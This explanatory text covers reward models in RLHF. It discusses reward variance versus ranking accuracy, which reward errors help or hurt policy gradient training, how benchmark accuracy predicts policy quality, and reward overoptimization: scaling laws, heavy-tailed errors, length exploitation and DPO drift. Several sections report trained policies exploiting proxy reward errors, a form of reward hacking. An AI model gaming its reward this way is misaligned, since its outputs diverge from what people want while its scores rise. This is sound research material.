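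$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. Each response counts in proportion to its probability, so one that the policy almost never writes hardly affects the result.

Suppose a policy answers the earlier election question in only three ways. Response C explains the system correctly, A admits ignorance, and B is fluent but wrong. Both of the invented reward models below rank the responses correctly. The policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. Policy gradient training changes each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, shown here as the "push".

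| Response | Probability | Reward, wide model | Push, wide model | Reward, narrow model | Push, narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 1.00 | 0.105 | 0.52 | 0.0034 |
| A | 50% | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.0070 |
| B | 40% | −1.00 | −0.380 | 0.46 | −0.0104 |

The reward variance is 0.62 for the wide model and 0.0005 for the narrow one. If the wide model's scores are also the gold reward, both models have an accuracy of 100%, but the gold reward at first rises 37 times more slowly under the narrow model than under the wide one.

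In best-of-n sampling the two models would do equally well, because both pick C whenever it is among the samples, which happens 81% of the time with 16 samples. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at this task, because a perfectly accurate model always picks the sample with the highest gold reward.

### A lower limit on training time

For policy gradient methods, Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t_\gamma$ until the policy's average reward has risen by $\gamma$ satisfies

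$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{c}{L^2J^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The expectation is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum response length, $J$ measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to changes in its weights, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and the strength of the KL penalty. The minimum time doubles if the variance is eight times lower, and is ten times as long if the variance is a thousand times lower. This limit applies to both the gold reward and the proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is.

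Low reward variance makes the gradient small. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly once the weights began to move, but Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy stays in a flat region for a long time.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the policy chooses tokens through a softmax (as language models do), and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. In principle, $J$ could grow during training and make up for low variance, although this did not appear in the experiments. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

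Two further theorems cover simple policies like the one in the table. The first shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. This can happen when the accurate model gives almost the same reward to every likely response, while the inaccurate one scores a single good response far above the rest, so the policy quickly improves by learning to write it. The second shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out one good response is useful for a policy that sometimes writes it, but gives almost no signal to a policy that practically never does.

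### A perfectly accurate reward model that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the gold reward and relabeled UltraFeedback comparisons with it. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and on-policy pairs, in which the policy had written both responses. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which lowers the variance without changing any ranking.

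| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
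| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the shrunken gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models whose variance was around 0.6. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

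Razin and colleagues report that this lead did not last, because with a proxy the gold reward levels off sooner and may then fall as the policy exploits the proxy's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance.

The next table shows how each property correlated with improvement after one epoch across the six reward models. The last row averages the variance with the accuracy on both kinds of response.

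| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in the reward used for training | Correlation with gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend heavily on the artificial sixth model, which combined perfect accuracy with slow training, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Ranking the five trained models by reward variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them can't reveal which of the two helped. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes from the artificial model and the run on the gold reward.

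The link between reward variance and the gold reward was also weaker in four variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold reward, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 for the gain in the training reward. Variance mostly predicts how fast a policy raises its training reward, and whether people would like the result still depends on accuracy.

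Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four published reward models. For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in the training reward. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' responses, at 64% to 68%, and it never produced the largest gain in gold reward. Each of the other three did so for at least one policy.

### Rescaling and group normalization

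Multiplying rewards by 10 increases their variance a hundredfold, but it may not speed up training that low variance has slowed. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it did not change the trends. They point out that when the true gradient is small, sampling error can dominate the estimate, and rescaling amplifies the error along with the gradient. Their optimizer, Adam, may also contribute, because it adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying every reward by the same number therefore has little effect except to weaken the KL penalty relative to the rewards.

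Multiplying all rewards by one number also can't fix the artificial reward model, which shrank the rewards on only half of the prompts. Razin and colleagues had already put all reward models on a common scale, using one mean and one standard deviation for all prompts together, but half of the prompts still gave almost no signal. Training with this model was therefore close to training on only the other half, although they saw similar trends when they changed the share of prompts affected and the amount of shrinkage.

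GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt, which removes differences of scale, so it should largely restore the lost signal. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt. With groups of two, GRPO's advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the order of the two rewards matters, which favors a perfectly accurate reward model. They did not test GRPO with such a model, since they used it only with the four published reward models.

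Those runs give some indirect evidence that GRPO's group normalization may weaken the effect of reward variance. With RLOO, the best of the four reward models raised the gold reward of a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy by 17% more than the worst. With GRPO, the difference was 6%, within the variation between runs. The gap also narrowed for a second Llama policy, from 28% to 14%, but widened for a Pythia policy. The four reward models also differ in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance.

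The tiny differences in the shrunken gold reward were all in the right direction, so enlarging them could only help. With a learned reward model, such small differences may be only noise in its estimates, and enlarging them would then make the policy learn faster but partly from that noise.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance is one number per prompt, so it doesn't show which errors slow a policy's learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on the gold reward during policy gradient training.

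| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling reward | Harmful: learning can stall around it |
| A response gets a wrong reward that is below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong reward | Benign for a limited amount of training |
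| A mediocre but likely response gets a low reward | Can be beneficial: the policy reaches the best response sooner |

The beneficial case follows from the rule that determines the "push" in the first table. A got a stronger push than C, although C was better, because the policy wrote A five times as often.

A more extreme example shows how learning can stall. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and 79 bad responses each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.62. The best response gets a push of $0.01\times1.62=0.016$, and the mediocre one gets $0.20\times1.42=0.284$. Because probabilities must add up to one, the rapid rise of the mediocre response at first makes the best response less likely. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, the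 average reward is close to 0.8. The best response then has an advantage of only 0.2, and the policy almost never samples it.

If a faulty reward model instead gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98. Training then pushes slightly against the mediocre response, and the best response becomes more likely from the start. Shang and colleagues simulated policies with these three reward levels. The policy trained with the correct rewards first concentrated on the mediocre response and stagnated, but the one trained with the error moved directly to the best response.

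The delay can provably be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. But the guaranteed delay grows slowly relative to the total training time. If the best response starts with probability $p$, the time to escape the mediocre response grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the error takes at most a constant multiple of $p^{-1}$. Making the best response a million times rarer increases the ratio between these bounds by a factor of only 2.9. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and responses that have nothing in common. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to write the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one. If the two responses push the policy in opposite directions, it may never reach the best one.

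The result on rare responses holds only for a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer an overrated response has to be for the error in its reward to make no difference. An error that has no effect early on may matter later, after the policy has learned to write the overrated response.

Partial credit can cause the same problem when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally difficult, both rewards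 tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal if the policy never follows both instructions.

### Accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues used these categories to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a wrongly ordered pair as an error only if the worse response scores at least as high as the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose the policy averages 0, and a reward model gives −0.5 to the better response and −0.2 to the worse one. This pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will tend to make both responses less likely. A second version also gives more weight to pairs of responses that the policy is likely to write.

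The experiment covered four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models, with three training runs for each combination. ArmoRM again provided the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Weighting pairs by their probability did not consistently help.

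Even so, the rank correlations between these measures and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Shang and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can predict this gain, because rankings leave out how much better one response is than another. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 prompts also predicted the results markedly worse than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

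### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

Other studies have found much stronger correlations, especially for methods that use only the order of the rewards, such as best-of-n sampling. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They measured how much a policy's gold reward rose when it was optimized against a proxy, as a share of the rise when it was optimized against the gold reward itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that uses a critic.

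Proxies with similar accuracy still gave quite different results. Wen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma$ for the noise and $\sigma_r$ for the gold reward. Each extra point of proxy reward would then bring an average of $d=\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ points of gold reward, and the accuracy would be

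$$\text{acc}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{180^\circ}$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain would be real, and at 90% accuracy about 90% would be. A developer could then predict the loss from accuracy alone. But some of the real proxies were far from this relationship. Strong optimization hardly lowered the gold reward with one gold reward model, but with another it lowered the gold reward for nearly every proxy. The proxies' errors must have had some structure that a count of wrong pairs does not capture.

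How well accuracy predicts results also depends on how researchers measure it. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. The most informative pairs contrasted a very good response with an average one for PPO, and an average response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling. A plausible explanation is that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to compare better responses. Calibration error correlated only weakly with results, at 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO.

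In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used people's votes to judge the trained policies. Nine reward models each selected responses to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters on each selection. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies. Of the measures tested, accuracy on human preferences best predicted the policies' Arena scores. The published scores give a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy on difficult prompts and the policy's Arena score. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's score in its worst category. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they compared many measures on only nine reward models, so the highest correlation is probably somewhat inflated.

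Training with a poorly chosen reward model could bring no improvement. The starting model scored 1178 points. Four of the nine policies trained from it scored slightly lower, although the differences were within the margin of error. The best policy scored 1216.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. The experiments trained small T5 policies to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Similarly, in the creative writing experiment described earlier, answer-only judges were less accurate than thinking judges but usually trained better policies.

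Reward variance may explain part of this. For relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, however, the reward model that trained the best policy gave less varied rewards. Chen and colleagues also report the overall spread of rewards during training, which can differ from the spread within each prompt. The evidence for the paradox is also weak. The reward models that scored the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used for training, so their errors could account for a small advantage for moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested one dataset and one reward model architecture.

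When reward models have similar accuracy, a real relationship between accuracy and policy quality can also be hard to detect. *R-Align* (2026) compared generative reward models whose accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark was between 73% and 76%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also checked whether the reward model's reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95, so correct verdicts based on unsound reasoning seem to be a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training.

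How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on what the benchmark tests. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks. Researchers who introduce a benchmark have a reason to look for such results, but a benchmark that resembles the policy's final task should predict performance on that task better. General benchmarks are less reliable, and in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result on Arena-Hard.

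### Reward models and policies with different origins

The largest comparison comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,865 prompts on six subjects, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. In most subjects, the reward model chooses among four responses, as described earlier. One subject has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. There, a reward model gets credit for scoring the right answers close together and well above the wrong ones, so the subject tests the sizes of the score differences as well as the order.

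Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

The results with PPO were different. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Very weak reward models led to poor results, but policy quality quickly levelled off as benchmark scores rose. Decent reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may explain part of the levelling-off, because a policy that later got worse would still look good.

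Even with high-scoring reward models, results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, for example when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3 SFT. Both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap between reward models with different starting models.

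The cause is unclear. A reward model that starts from the policy's own weights may be better at judging the kinds of responses the policy writes, which would fit the Pythia experiment, where on-policy accuracy was important. But Wen and colleagues found that measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve predictions. A shared origin isn't always necessary, since Razin and colleagues raised the gold reward of Pythia policies with reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model directly.

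## Reward model size and the limits of optimization

A policy trained to score higher on a reward model will find some of that model's errors, even if the model was well chosen. The reward model's size partly determines how far training can go before the gold reward falls.

### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose half of a policy's responses have a gold reward of 1 and half have −1. The reward model's score is the gold reward plus an independent error that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A quarter of the responses then score 2, half score 0 and a quarter score −2. The error averages zero over all responses, but it is 1 for every response that scores 2. A high score therefore suggests that a response is good, but also that the reward model overrates it.

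We can calculate the size of this effect when both quantities follow a normal distribution. Let $X$ be the gold reward, $Z$ an independent error and $S=X+Z$ the proxy reward, with $X$ and $Z$ both averaging zero. Define

$$k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

and look at the remainder $X-kS$. Its covariance with the score is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X-kS,\,S)=\operatorname{Var}(X)-k\big(\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)\big)=0$$

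Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=ks$, and the expected gold gain is $k$ times the proxy gain. The earlier calculation by Wen and colleagues relies on this relationship. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves it and shows that it also holds approximately when the errors are not normal but stay within a small range.

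When $X$ and $Z$ have equal variances, $k$ is one half. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy reward of 2.50, made up of 1.25 points of gold reward and 1.25 points of error. For the best of 1,000 responses, the average proxy reward is 4.58 and the average gold reward is 2.29.

Half of the apparent gain is false, but the gold reward still rises with every increase in $n$. A noisier reward model makes $k$ smaller without making it negative. Independent normal errors therefore can't explain a fall in a policy's gold reward during training.

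### Errors outside the training data

One explanation is that the errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. Suppose the gold reward of an answer that is $L$ hundred words long is $2L-L^2/4$, so the ideal length is 400 words. The reward model was trained only on answers of 100 to 200 words, where longer is better, and has learned the line $0.5+1.25L$.

| Length in words | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Error |
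|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 1.50 |
| 600 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 10.50 | 10.50 |

For answers between 100 and 200 words long, the error never exceeds 0.07, so a test on similar answers would show almost no error. But a policy trained on this reward would improve until its answers reached 400 words and then get worse, while its proxy reward kept rising.

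Real policies exploit length. *A Long Way to Go* measured how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning remained among responses of similar length. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain remained. The figure was 27% for a dataset of conversations and 53% for technical questions.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one in 56% of comparisons, almost the same as the 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The judges may favor long answers themselves, so these results don't show that people would prefer either trained policy to the starting one.

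### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare but enormous errors can also keep the gold reward from improving. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

For example, suppose the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error above $z$ is $1/z^3$ for $z$ above 1. An error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 responses. A gold reward above 5 together with an error above 15 occurs about once in 12 billion. So almost all responses that score above 20 are of ordinary quality. If the errors were also normal with a standard deviation of 1, a response that scored 20 would most likely have a gold reward of 10 and an error of 10.

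Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens whenever the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does. As the required score rises, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to that of the starting policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

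A KL penalty does not rule this out. With the errors above, responses with errors over 1,000 originally had a probability of one in a billion. A policy that wrote such responses one percent of the time would raise its average reward by at least 10 points at a KL distance of about 0.15. A policy that wrote responses with errors over a million once in every 100,000 responses would raise it by as much at a KL distance of only 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also have high rewards, so training would not necessarily find these.

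They also tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Writing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would move a policy by a KL distance of about 13 but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although nobody can search every possible response.

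Kwa and colleagues also prove that light-tailed errors that are independent of quality allow the gold reward to keep rising. So if real errors are light-tailed and the gold reward falls, the errors must depend on quality.

This dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses, with a gold reward between −1 and 1, have any error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2, a mediocre response can score 10 with an error of about five standard deviations. To score as high, a response without error would have to be ten standard deviations better than average. The highest-scoring responses are therefore mostly mediocre, and the policy's gold reward can't rise above 1 however strongly it is optimized.

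### A reward model in place of people

The experiment by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI was the first to measure overoptimization systematically. Human labels for every stage of every training run would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. This model scored pairs of responses from the policy, and the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring response as better, which produced 100,000 comparisons. They used 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

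They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty. All the models were from the GPT-3 family. The researchers set the starting policy's average reward to zero.

They plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n sampling, we can calculate this distance exactly. A response that scores better than a share $u$ of all responses is $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely to be the winner as it is to be a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

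$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL distance is 1.8 for $n=16$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$.

The square root is a natural scale because, for small changes to a policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the KL distance in proportion to the square of that size. The proxy reward rose roughly linearly with $d$, although the linear fit was not precise.

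Averaged over many questions, the gold reward rose and then fell in a smooth curve, but results for single questions vary more erratically. For one riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from 10 responses, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. It selected a description of a tornado from 100 responses, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. It selected a definition of a pothole from 30,000 responses, with a gold reward of 0.55.

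### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found these curves by trying different formulas, not by deriving them:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

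The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$, where the gold reward is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted reward models of every size, so $b$ alone accounted for the differences between them. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The next table uses invented values to show the effect of halving $b$ when $a=1$.

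| Method | $b$ | $d$ at the peak | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.125 | 4.0 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 |

Halving $b$ doubles the best possible result of best-of-n sampling, but reaching it takes about 24 million samples instead of 148. In reinforcement learning, the peak moves much further. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimization and a better result. A developer who stopped at the smaller model's peak would miss most of the benefit.

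Gao and colleagues suggest that $a$ and $b$ reflect different errors. Ordinary noise would make $a$ smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, as in the normal case above. Errors on responses unlike the training data would produce $b$, and the decline of $b$ with reward model size would mean that larger models score such responses more accurately. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

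Reinforcement learning also had to move the policy a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a much larger distance. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

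### Comparisons, policy size and the KL penalty

More comparisons also raised the gold reward, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 gave 0.655, so the improvement came from new examples rather than more training steps.

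Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. They did not need noticeably less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

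Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes the researchers tested, reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy did start with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization.

At a given KL distance, policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, which ending training early would also have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

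They also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting new comparisons during training. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from replacing the reward model. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers did not test these assumptions.

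### A test with two halves of the human data

In an earlier test, Anthropic's researchers split a set of real human comparisons in half. They trained policies against reward models built from one half and scored each policy with a second reward model trained on the other half. The policies had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

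In one run, the scores from the two reward models began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually did badly when a 52-billion-parameter model scored them. The researchers concluded that larger reward models are more robust, as the OpenAI experiment showed.

The comparison somewhat favored the large reward models. A 52-billion-parameter judge probably shares more errors with a 52-billion-parameter reward model than with a small one, because both come from the same pretrained model. Policies that exploited those shared errors would still have scored well.

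### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Policies trained with methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that they still get worse if they move too far from the model they started from. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

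The win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With weak penalties, policies usually did best after training on a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model declined much less, and hardly at all with IPO.

OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$, the form OpenAI found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

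The rise and fall has a different explanation here, because DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new responses. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the compared responses change relative to each other. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If all three start equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probability. A policy that produces each of those two half the time therefore has the same loss as one that produces each 10% of the time and the unrated response 80%.

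Real datasets leave almost every possible response unrated. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences not in the data.

The smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues predicted DPO's implied reward for each response from its length, and the predictions were much more accurate for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Correcting for length during training changed the results at each KL distance but did not prevent the decline. Since the policy and the implied reward model are the same network here, the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model.

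### What later experiments changed

The OpenAI experiment did not produce a clear formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026 by treating optimization as a choice among responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. If these have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a policy at KL distance $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which fits the early rise with $d$. The comparisons set a second limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, so the policy can't do better than choosing the best of those. Together,

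$$\text{gold gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. With $p=1$, the limit from the data is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000.

This argument assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other, but a reward model is useful because it generalizes. Even so, the predicted shape fitted the experiments described earlier. With a proxy of 0.6 billion parameters and noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. The logarithm itself explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which fits better, although tests with larger proxies slightly favored the square root. Growth in direct proportion to $M$ explained only 57%.

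The close fit also makes a sharp threshold near 2,000 comparisons unlikely in these experiments, which started at 600. Aouad and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which had much better pretraining than the GPT-3 models, and this may explain why fewer comparisons were enough. They optimized by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy and did not train a policy.

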